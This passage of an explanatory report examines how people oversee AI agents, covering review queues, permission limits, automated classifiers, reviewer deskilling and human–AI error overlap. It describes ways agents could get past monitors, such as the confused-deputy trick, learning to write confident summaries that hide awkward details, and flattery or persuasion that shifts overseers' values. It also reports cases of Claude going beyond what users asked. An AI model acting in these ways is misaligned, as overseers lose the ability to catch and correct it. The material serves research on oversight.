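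Suppose each of the refund team's plans covers 60 actions. The supervisor then receives 10 plans an hour instead of 600 actions, so she could review all the work by spending five minutes on each plan. People also seem to question plans more readily than single steps. By the queue formula, a plan would wait 25 minutes on average before its review. An agent that takes five hours to carry out a plan, and has nothing else to do during the wait and review, would lose about 9% of its time.

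Understanding AI answers the objection about speed with the example of a factory. An agent might draw up the blueprint in five minutes, but construction will still take months or years, so a week of review hardly delays the opening. Review might also reveal something the chief executive forgot to ask for. This reply is convincing where the work is slow, but weaker for work that is finished in seconds, such as trading shares or blocking a cyberattack, where even a minute of review may be too long. Refunds fall in between, since a customer who waits days for a bank transfer may not notice another half-hour.

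The more serious weakness is that an agent may depart from its plan. The supervisor could approve refunds for every order that a courier lost in March, and the agents could then refund April's as well. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a written specification that lists a system's agents, tools, data and human checkpoints and sets limits on what the agents may do. Software outside the agents enforces the limits. The retailer could use something similar to block any payment outside the approved plan. However, the software can enforce only precisely stated limits, because it can easily check whether an order was lost in March but not whether the agents treated a customer fairly.

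### Holding what cannot be undone

A company can let reversible actions through and hold the rest for review. If 2% of the refund team's actions are irreversible, the supervisor receives 12 an hour and can spend four minutes on each. The held actions wait 16 minutes on average, and the other 98% go through without delay.

*SARC* gives each type of held action a reversibility window, the time within which the company can undo it without the cost growing. If the expected wait for a reviewer is longer than the window, review is too slow to help. The company then has to hire more reviewers, send them fewer cases or block that type of action outright. When no reviewer is free in time, *SARC* requires the system to refuse the action. Allowing it would remove the safeguard whenever the queue was long, which may be when the agents are behaving most strangely.

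The retailer can also lengthen the window. If its bank sends the day's refunds at 5 p.m., the supervisor can cancel a payment any time before then, and the agents can keep working while she reads. This delays payments by a few hours without slowing the agents.

Holding irreversible actions for review depends on someone sorting the actions correctly. A refund may be recoverable from an open account but not from a closed one. Harm can also build up from actions that are individually reversible. A thousand wrongly refused refunds are easy to correct, but only once someone notices them. Holding irreversible actions is therefore a good way to stop rare disasters, but it does little to help reviewers discover that the agents favour the wrong thing.

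### Limiting what agents can reach

Limits on access need almost no reviewing time. If each agent can pay out at most $2,000 a day, fifty agents can lose at most $100,000 a day, and an agent can't get round the limit by splitting one refund into two. Understanding AI points out that such limits are easier to apply to agents than to employees. An employee needs broad access because they do many jobs in a week, but a company can create a separate copy of an agent for each task and give it only the files that task requires.

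In a team, limits on individual agents may not be enough. Reid and colleagues describe the "confused deputy", an agent that uses its own permissions on behalf of another agent that lacks them. An agent that only reads customers' messages can't send money, but it might ask the payment agent to, and the payment agent might treat the request as authorised. Under *SARC*'s rule, an action may use only the permissions that every agent in the chain of requests holds. Taken literally, the rule would also stop ordinary refunds that begin with the message-reading agent, so the retailer would have to give that agent a narrow permission to start them.

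Limits don't slow down agents that stay within them, so the objection about speed has little force here. But refund agents have to pay real customers, and any limit that removed the risk of those payments would also keep the agents from doing their job. Limits also don't prevent an agent from pursuing a wrong aim within them, such as spending a $2,000 allowance unfairly.

Understanding AI suggests that people can let a confined agent finish and then see whether they like the result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues instead that output review misses too many errors and that people need to assess agents while they run. The experiment with silent defects supports the second view, since most participants accepted faulty code that had passed its checks. But someone supervising fifty agents has the least time for this kind of review. A reader of the Understanding AI essay objected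 that a sandbox holds only an AI that can't break out of it, and that human approval protects only against an AI that can't persuade people to approve. The essay's writer doubts that superintelligence will arrive, and the essay's argument is much weaker for anyone who expects it.

### Slowing agents at set points

If the retailer slowed all its agents until one person could read everything, each agent could take only 1.2 actions an hour instead of 12, and the retailer would lose 90% of its output. A pause makes more sense when something has changed.

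For example, the retailer could hold the first 60 decisions after every change to the agents' instructions. The agents would produce them in six minutes, and the supervisor would need an hour to read them. If the new instructions made one decision in ten wrong and she caught 40% of the wrong ones, she would have a 91% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.96⁶⁰). A shared blind spot would lower that figure, as before. Each change would add a delay of about an hour, which is short if the instructions change once a week. Software companies do something similar when they release new code to 1% of users first.

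Reid and colleagues recommend another trigger, based on the reviewers. The company sets a maximum workload per reviewer and tracks signs of strain, such as how long items have waited in the queue, the time spent on each approval and the share of planted faults that reviewers catch. When the load passes the limit, the system has to slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. This slows the work most on the busiest days, when managers will be most tempted to raise the limit.

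### Sending people only the suspicious cases

A program can examine all 600 actions an hour and send the supervisor only those it flags as suspicious. If it flags 5%, she receives 30 an hour. If each takes her a minute to review, she is busy half the time and a flagged action waits a minute on average. The other 95% proceed without waiting for her, so the objection about speed hardly applies.

The reviewer has less spare capacity than it seems, because suspicious cases are usually harder. If each took two minutes, she would be at full capacity and the queue would grow without limit. The same would happen at one minute each if the program flagged 10%. *SARC* points out that a company has to choose its rule for flagging cases and its number of reviewers together.

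Cases can also arrive in bursts, which average workloads don't show. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one operator overseeing ten robots would be busy only 8.5% to 31% of the time, depending on the task, but warns that these averages don't limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long they might wait. If a courier lost a lorryload of parcels and all fifty agents flagged a case at once, then at one minute per review the last case would wait 49 minutes.

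Flagging more cases can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 50 cases, then becomes steadily less reliable until she catches only 20% of dangerous actions. When the program sent her all 125 actions in the test, 39% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent her only the riskiest 72%, 22% got through. This result follows from Turan's assumption about fatigue, which was not tested on people. The test set was also unusual because two-thirds of its actions needed human review. But if reviewers tire in roughly this way, each harmless case they read makes them a little more likely to miss a harmful one.

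*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2025 result in which sending reviewers selected cases instead of all of them raised the share of true problems they detected by about 15%, at the same low rate of false alarms. The gain for the refund team could be much larger, because its supervisor can't read everything. If the flagged 5% contains three-quarters of all the faulty actions and she still catches 40% of those, she stops 30% of all faults, compared with 4% when she reads a random tenth.

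The main drawback of this approach is the faults the program misses, however many there are. Under random review, every action had a one-in-ten chance of reaching a person, but now people never see the actions that the program classifies as harmless. If the program applies the same wrong interpretation of the policy as the agents, nobody will review the resulting faults.

The supervisor can use some of her spare time to cover this gap. If she reads the 30 flagged cases each hour and then 20 chosen at random from the other 570, a 40% catch rate gives her a 1.4% chance of catching any one unflagged fault. That is too low to prevent a disaster, but if the fault occurs 100 times, she has a 76% chance of catching it at least once, and the first catch comes after 71 occurrences on average. She has to read the flagged cases first because payments are waiting on them, but she can leave the random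 ones until the afternoon because the agents have already acted and she is checking whether to change their instructions.

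## Does working with AI weaken the people who are meant to correct it?

How useful it is to review a random sample of an agent's work depends on how many of the errors in it the reviewer catches. That share seems to fall within a single session of approving commands. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, argues that "oversight degrades the overseer" over the long run too, because working with AI agents weakens the abilities that people need to oversee them.

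Mitchell and Ghosh, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper against building fully autonomous agents, still want people to oversee agents. They object to how companies handle that oversight now. They want developers and employers to give reviewers' attention and skill as much importance as the agents' capabilities.

### An irony from 1983

The concern that automation weakens the people who supervise it is older than AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes factories and aircraft whose designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operator. The operator had to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed, but automation had removed the daily work that kept people able to do so. Bainbridge described several separate problems, which need different remedies.

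One is loss of practice. An experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may lose her skill, and she has to take over just when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. The damage can also take a generation to appear, because the first supervisors of an automated plant learned by running it by hand and their successors will not. At the retailer, a clerk who decided refunds for ten years may recognise a forged courier receipt at a glance, but a replacement who has only watched agents may never have handled a claim.

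A skilled supervisor can also lose track of what the system is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi think agents make keeping track harder, because their plans, tool use and messages to each other appear quickly and may change or vanish. But a supervisor can catch up in less than an hour, while a lost skill may take months to rebuild.

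The remaining problem is that people defer to automated aids. They tend to miss what the aid fails to flag and to follow its bad advice, a pattern called automation bias. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites research finding that experts show this bias too, and that training and instructions have not prevented it. Bainbridge pointed out that the job itself invites deference, since operators must judge the decisions of a machine that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do.

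### Has anyone measured a loss of skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. In the three months before the tool was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 examinations they did without the tool.

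Loss of practice is unlikely to explain such a quick fall. The doctors had nearly 28 years' experience on average, and the centres used the AI only on some days, so they still did 47% of their examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when they worked without the AI. That is worrying, but it may be easier to reverse than forgetting how to do the job.

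The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The detection rate with the AI was 25.3%, also lower than the doctors' earlier unaided rate, though that difference could be chance. Different patients or hurried examinations might explain both falls. The researchers adjusted for age and sex but had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

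*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise almost disappeared once the analysis allowed for which doctor did each examination. The three with the lowest starting rates did 44% of that group's examinations before using AI and 12% afterwards.

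The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Poland, the odds of finding a growth fell by 31% after adjustment, with a margin of error from 11% to 47%. Among experienced doctors in Norway, the estimated fall was 7%, with a margin of error from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. A modest loss would be consistent with both results. The Norwegian study was also a weak test of dependence, because the AI hadn't improved the experienced doctors' detection and they may never have relied on it.

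Randomised experiments have found clearer effects, but over much shorter periods. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Those given GPT-4 did 48% better in maths practice, but 17% worse than other students in a later exam without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues had adults work on fraction problems for about 15 minutes, some with AI, and then took the AI away without warning. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, with 585 people, those who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those who had not.

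How people used the AI seemed to matter. Those who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. The groups had started at similar levels, but people chose how to use the AI, so the gap may partly reflect other differences between them.

These experiments tested learning and effort immediately after people used AI. They didn't test whether people lose skills they already have, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) concludes that such results don't establish lasting skill loss. None of the participants supervised agents. The claim that months of supervising agents makes people worse at it is therefore plausible but unproven.

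Companies may also have a reason to let skills lapse. In a mathematical model by Gan and Gan, an organisation weighs the cost of keeping its staff in practice against the cost of errors. A better automated check makes human skill less useful while the check is working, so the organisation pays for less practice. In their example, an organisation with a weaker check detects 86.8% of errors in normal times and 75.0% when the check first fails. With the best check, it detects 99.3% in normal times but only 21.5% when the check first fails. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they illustrate how a retailer could sensibly improve its refund checks every year and end up with no staff able to take over when the checks fail.

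### When the reviewer's values move

A supervisor who loses skill misses errors. If her values move towards the agents' values, she may see the same decisions and no longer consider them errors. This particularly threatens value correction, because the retailer measures the agents against her judgment.

Suppose a supervisor at a retailer would grant 60 of every 100 borderline late returns, while the AI agents she oversees grant only 40 of those 60. She disagrees with 20 decisions. After six months of reading the agents' reasons for refusing, she would grant only 45, including the same 40, so she now disagrees with 5. The retailer's records show that disagreement has fallen by three-quarters, although the agents haven't changed.

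Experiments suggest that AI can move people's moral judgments in this way. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that argued either from fixed moral rules or from overall consequences. People's judgments moved towards their model's approach and were still closer to it two weeks later. By then, the gap between the groups in how much weight they gave to moral rules had shrunk from 0.90 to 0.53 standard deviations, a decay that Lyu and colleagues call slight. Participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

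In a smaller experiment, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their views. The shift was larger after two weeks than straight after the conversations, and the participants didn't realise the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

Both experiments used models instructed to push one view, and refund agents wouldn't normally have such instructions. But agents that justify every decision to a supervisor give her a steady supply of arguments for their way of deciding. The influence in each refund case would be weaker than in the experiments, but it could continue for years. Nobody seems to have measured its effect.

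Flattery works differently, because it strengthens views people already hold. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a more critical one. People who talked to the flattering model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends than those who talked to the critical one. They also trusted the model more and rated its answers 9% higher.

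If the retailer's policy team has written an unfair rule, agents that flatter the team will make the team less likely to reconsider it. The agents' values would then match the team's, but both would be wrong by the standards of customers or the law. The team's satisfaction with the agents would be poor evidence that the rule was fair.

Evidence from ordinary use is more reassuring, though limited. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 had severe potential to distort value judgments, and they found no case where such a distortion had visibly happened.

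But they could detect such a case only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. They would miss a supervisor whose standards had shifted too gradually for the supervisor to notice. The risk also varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software. The risk for decisions about what is fair to a customer probably falls somewhere in between.

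### How approvals could make the problem worse

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe a loop through which weak review could make agents harder to review. For the refund team, it would work like this:

1. A tired supervisor approves refunds whose explanations sound confident, without checking the orders.
2. The system records her approvals as successes.
3. A developer trains the agents to produce more of whatever she approved.
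4. The agents learn to write short, confident summaries that leave out awkward details.
5. The supervisor has less to question, so she checks even less.

This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever a company measures approval but wants carefully checked, correct decisions. Suppose a tired supervisor approves 80% of doubtful refunds when the agent explains the doubts, and 95% when it gives only a confident summary. Training the agent on her approvals favours the summary. An alert supervisor might approve 50% of the refunds with full explanations but only 30% of those with bare summaries, because she wants to see the evidence, so training on her approvals would favour explanations. The same training method can therefore make agents easier or harder to oversee, depending on how carefully people review.

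*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI systems that do safety research. Training on human feedback makes their work appear correct to human judges, so the remaining errors are likely to be ones that reviewers miss.

There is evidence for some of these steps, but nobody has observed the whole loop. People reward some outputs that may be bad for them. In Claude's feedback data, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Users were less positive when they had acted on Claude's advice and visibly regretted it, but by then the advice had already affected them.

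Training doesn't necessarily pass these preferences on. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 made-up prompts likely to produce disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering ones. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, which may have offset what users like in the moment. The loop is therefore a risk that developers can reduce, but this model did little to make answers less disempowering.

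A retailer that rents its model can create a milder version of this problem without any training, by letting agents stop asking for approval after people have carelessly approved a long run of requests.

### Will the problem solve itself?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. They cite users' reports of fading attention and reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI.

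Searching and authorising do differ, but the evidence for lasting harm is weaker. Self-reports and brain measurements during essay writing don't show that people become worse at catching an agent's errors, and the Norwegian doctors did about as well after using AI as before. People also need feedback to adapt. A doctor may eventually hear about a missed cancer, but a supervisor who approves a wrong refund may never find out.

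Others expect better tools to solve the problem, such as clearer explanations and fuller records of what an agent did. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi partly agree, but they point out that using an explanation takes skill and attention, and that explanations can be wrong or make people trust a bad recommendation more. A better display also won't help a supervisor whose employer gives her six seconds per case. Better tools could still do a lot to reduce the loss of awareness, which is largely a problem of finding the right information quickly.

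The most ambitious objection is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. The authors reply that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that agents serving people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them. They add that training on people's ratings can't replace oversight if the raters' own judgment has declined. This last reply is strong against alignment methods that depend on those ratings, but weaker against methods that use AI feedback instead, which the authors say are becoming more common. Using AI feedback would avoid approvals from tired supervisors, but it would also remove one way people can correct the system.

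### Keeping reviewers capable

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi list more than 20 remedies, most of them from research on other kinds of automation. Few have been tested with people who supervise AI agents.

Unaided practice has the longest record as a way to maintain skills. Gan and Gan describe US rules that require airline pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter, or do 40 supervised hours before they return to duty. In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent flying predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total experience did. This suggests that a long career doesn't make up for a lack of recent practice, but it doesn't prove that practice rules work, because pilots who fly more may differ in other ways.

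Reviewers have to practice before the automated check fails, because retraining them afterward would come too late. If they lose a tenth of their remaining ability each month and retraining takes effect only in the fourth month, they must start 37% above the minimum to remain adequate until then (1 / 0.9³ = 1.37).

Rotating people between aided and unaided work has less support. The Polish centres already alternated between days with and without AI, and detection on the unaided days still fell. If AI caused the fall, alternating didn't prevent it. Rotation can relieve fatigue, but each person who takes over needs time to learn what the agents have been doing.

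Planted errors are more useful for measuring a decline than for preventing one. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Twenty planted errors among the roughly 10,000 decisions a supervisor reads in a month would hardly affect her trust. But with so few, a supervisor whose true catch rate is 40% would typically catch between 4 and 12 in a month. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest that missed errors could trigger a break or retraining, but one bad month is weak evidence of a decline. A year's results would give her catch rate to within about six percentage points. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results against staff.

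Some experimental evidence supports changing how the AI helps. In the trial by Bastani and colleagues, a tutor that guided students instead of simply giving them answers largely avoided the harm to their exam results. A refund agent could similarly show the supervisor the order, the policy and any conflicting evidence before it recommends a decision.

In a stricter version, she records her own decision before she sees the agent's. This is close to the opposite of Himmelreich's advice to commit in advance to deferring to the AI. Recording her decision first prevents the agent's answer from influencing hers, but it takes longer, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite early evidence that users may dislike designs that reduce overreliance. A supervisor couldn't do this for every refund. If she decided ten a day from scratch at five minutes each, it would take about a tenth of her working time and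 keep her in practice.

The retailer could also use those decisions to notice if her values were shifting. It could give the same cases to employees who never work with the agents, and to a few customers. If only the supervisors had moved towards the agents' way of deciding, the agents would be the likely cause. If everyone had moved, the standard might have changed, and the policy team would have a reason to revise the rules.

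## Do people and automated checks together do better than either alone?

Maintaining supervisors' skills costs money. If a company already has a good automated check, adding a supervisor helps only to the extent that the supervisor catches what the check misses. If both overlook forged receipts, using them together doesn't protect against forgery.

Anthropic's experiment with planted commands shows how large the overlap can be, because the testers and auto mode's classifier judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. Anthropic published the totals and the disagreements, and the other figures follow by subtraction:

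| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone stopped 89.0% of the commands. Stopping every command that either the classifier or the testers refused would have raised this to 89.6% (943 commands). The testers usually refused 13.6% of commands, so if their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed. They refused only 6, apparently because the commands that got past the classifier looked more innocent to people too.

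Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula for this overlap. If two reviewers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the harmful actions, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the chance that both reviewers miss is *p*₁*p*₂. The classifier missed 11% and the testers 86%, so unrelated errors would have produced about 100 shared misses. There were 110, which makes ρ about 0.09. That is low, but the testers missed so much that ρ could not have exceeded 0.14 even if they had approved every command the classifier allowed. A low correlation is therefore poor evidence that a second reviewer adds much.

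The testers' low catch rate mattered more than the overlap. Removing the overlap would have stopped only 10 more commands. Yan's participants caught 60% of harmful actions when they had to approve every step. A reviewer with that catch rate would have stopped about 70 of the 116 if her errors were unrelated to the classifier's, and together she and the classifier would have caught 96%.

Extra refusals also do harm when they block good actions. With the payoffs from the off-switch example, six more catches in 1,053 are worth about 0.03 per action, and wrongly refusing 0.3% of good actions would cancel that gain. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests in daily use, so the gain would disappear if a tenth of those rejections were mistakes.

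The rule for settling disagreements matters even more. If the testers had been able to overrule the classifier's blocks and had approved the same commands, they and the classifier together would have stopped only 137, slightly fewer than the testers stopped alone. But knowing that the classifier had blocked a command might have made the testers more careful.

### When people have the last word

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23 standard deviations. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

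That average combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study by Cabrera and others, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People classified 81% of bird pictures correctly on their own and 90% with the AI's help. They judged only 55% of hotel reviews correctly as real or fake on their own and 69% with the AI's help, which was still below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the AI.

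These experiments used much weaker AI than companies have today. If the pattern still holds, better AI will have made losses more common where people make the final decision.

People and AI may do better together when people can learn how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers behind the pooled results and finds that most of the research gave people little chance to learn, such as through feedback on whether their decisions were right. Studies that did give this feedback had somewhat better combined results. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when people also got feedback and with losses when they didn't, perhaps because feedback teaches people when to trust an explanation. The studies differed in other ways too, so the feedback may not be the cause. But a retailer could test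 the idea cheaply by telling supervisors which of their approved refunds later proved wrong.

### Mistakes that differ

The strongest evidence that a weaker human can improve a stronger AI comes from medicine. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined about 40,000 physicians' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with the answers of five language models. Each physician and model separately gave a ranked list of possible diagnoses. A program then added up the votes, giving more weight to more accurate sources and half as much credit to a second-ranked diagnosis as to a first-ranked one.

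Four of the five models outperformed the average physician, and the five combined outperformed 85% of physicians. Yet adding a single physician's answers improved every model. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases. When a model missed it, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time, and a group of five physicians listed it 55% to 65% of the time. By comparison, Anthropic's testers refused only 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier allowed.

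The cases that the models missed were also harder for physicians, who listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of cases overall. But when a physician and a model were both wrong, they were less likely to give the same wrong answer than two models that were both wrong. Votes for the correct diagnosis could therefore add up while the wrong votes were spread over many diseases. A refund reviewer can only approve or refuse, so reviewers who get the same case wrong all give the same answer. The medical result therefore applies better to open questions, such as why complaints have risen, than to choices between two options.

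The study also used early models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and cases that editors had chosen partly for their teaching value. Zöller and colleagues think the gain would probably be smaller in real clinics.

Importantly, nobody using their method saw anyone else's answer before giving their own. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also favours combining independent judgments over giving people AI advice. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes a method in which a second expert is consulted only if the first one and the AI disagree. This saves a lot of expert time, but it misses mistakes that the first expert and the AI both make. Under this method, nobody would have rechecked the 110 commands that both the tester and the classifier let through in Anthropic's experiment.

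### What people preserve in a mixed group

A group can also drift without making an obvious error, and people might counteract that by keeping things that agents discard. In the story-writing experiment by Shiiku and colleagues, variety rose in the mixed network and fell in the AI-only one. GPT-4o kept little of the stories it received and returned repeatedly to cosmic themes, while people kept characters and objects. Shiiku and colleagues attribute the mixed network's growing variety to people preserving parts of the stories while GPT-4o added new material.

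For value drift, though, keeping the original content may matter more than variety. Words from the opening story, such as "John", "cat" and "keys", lasted to the end only in the all-human network. In the mixed network, people compromised with the AI's vocabulary. Nobody had asked the participants to protect the original story, so people asked to do so might do better.

*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) synthesizes research on mixed groups, including the medical and story-writing results. It concludes that mixing helps when people and AI make different errors and when people trust the AI neither too much nor too little. It attributes the story result to people supplying novelty and the AI supplying continuity, but Shiiku and colleagues found the reverse. A later review, *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues,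 2026), reports their finding correctly.

Hemmatian and colleagues acknowledge that many of the synthesis's more specific predictions are conjectures. In one that applies to the refund team, they predict that a person will do little good in the wrong role, whether as a gatekeeper, who controls what enters and leaves a group of agents, or as a supervisor, who checks the group's work for errors. If the retailer's main problem is forged documents reaching the agents, for example, a person who screens incoming documents may help more than one who reads finished decisions.

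### What automated checks get wrong

Human review adds the most where the automated check is weakest. In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for an earlier version of auto mode's classifier. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions, and it missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company. It did worst on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user asked for, missing 17% (about nine).

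With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions where an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test couldn't include harmful actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to shared code, and the classifier counted this as permission to overwrite the code's history. In other cases it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

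Suppose the retailer's manager tells the refund agents to "clear the March backlog", and they prepare to pay all 900 open claims. An automated check can easily flag 900 payments at once as unusual, but it can't determine whether she meant them to pay every claim or to approve or reject each one. As with an ambiguous policy, only the person who gave the instruction knows what it meant, and a hired reviewer would have to guess. The manager can answer without unusual vigilance if she is asked clearly before the payments go out.

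Someone also has to decide how strict the check should be, because the right setting depends on how much harm the company is willing to risk to avoid delays. Anthropic's classifier runs a quick filter, then a slower review of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the 52 cases but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the review cut mistaken blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. With the payoffs from the off-switch example, both stages together are worth 4.1 per action and the filter alone 3.9. If each harmful action did ten times as much damage, the filter alone would be better, at 45.9 against 41.5.

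When companies set up auto mode, they can also change the list of more than twenty kinds of action it blocks, add exceptions and specify which outside services it should trust. An automated check can take over much of the work of reviewing actions, but people still choose the criteria it enforces.

People can also improve the automated check. Anthropic later had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, look for artificial attacks that the classifier missed, and then strengthened the classifier. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. It caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The testers in Anthropic's other experiment stopped six extra commands by reviewing them one at a time, whereas a correction to the classifier affects every action it examines from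 then on.

### Would a second model do instead?

A second AI check costs less than a person and doesn't get tired, but it may repeat the first one's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap, and more so when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more similar as models grew more capable. Using a different kind of model may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all of one specialised judging model's confident errors.

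Gorbett and colleagues found that using a second check from another developer achieved little. They tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using simple programs that read each model's internal activity for signs of whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' activity, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Their formula shows that the share also depends on how often each model is wrong, so a very different second model can still be a poor check if it makes many errors.

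Gorbett and colleagues also devised a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The retailer could ask each of two checks whether a coat came back before the deadline and, separately, whether it came back after the deadline. If both checks answer "yes" to both questions, they must have accepted the same false statement. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the method misses the error. For models' written answers, Gorbett and colleagues found that up to 37% of the claims two models jointly accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 11% were.

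A second model could be a better second reviewer than a person, even though the medical study suggests that a person would differ more from the classifier. If the second model shared most of the classifier's weaknesses and caught only 30% of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier had allowed, it would still catch about 35, almost six times as many as the testers did.

### Helping people to check AI

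AI can also help people review. Jain and Bridgers, with colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested this on 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker and paid raters each judged whether the sentences were accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, individual raters 75.1%, and a majority vote among several raters 80.6%.

The researchers then used the AI's uncertainty to divide the work. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured how often its verdicts agreed. On the 280 sentences where no more than 62% of the verdicts matched, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority vote. Giving those sentences to the raters added about 30 correct answers and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

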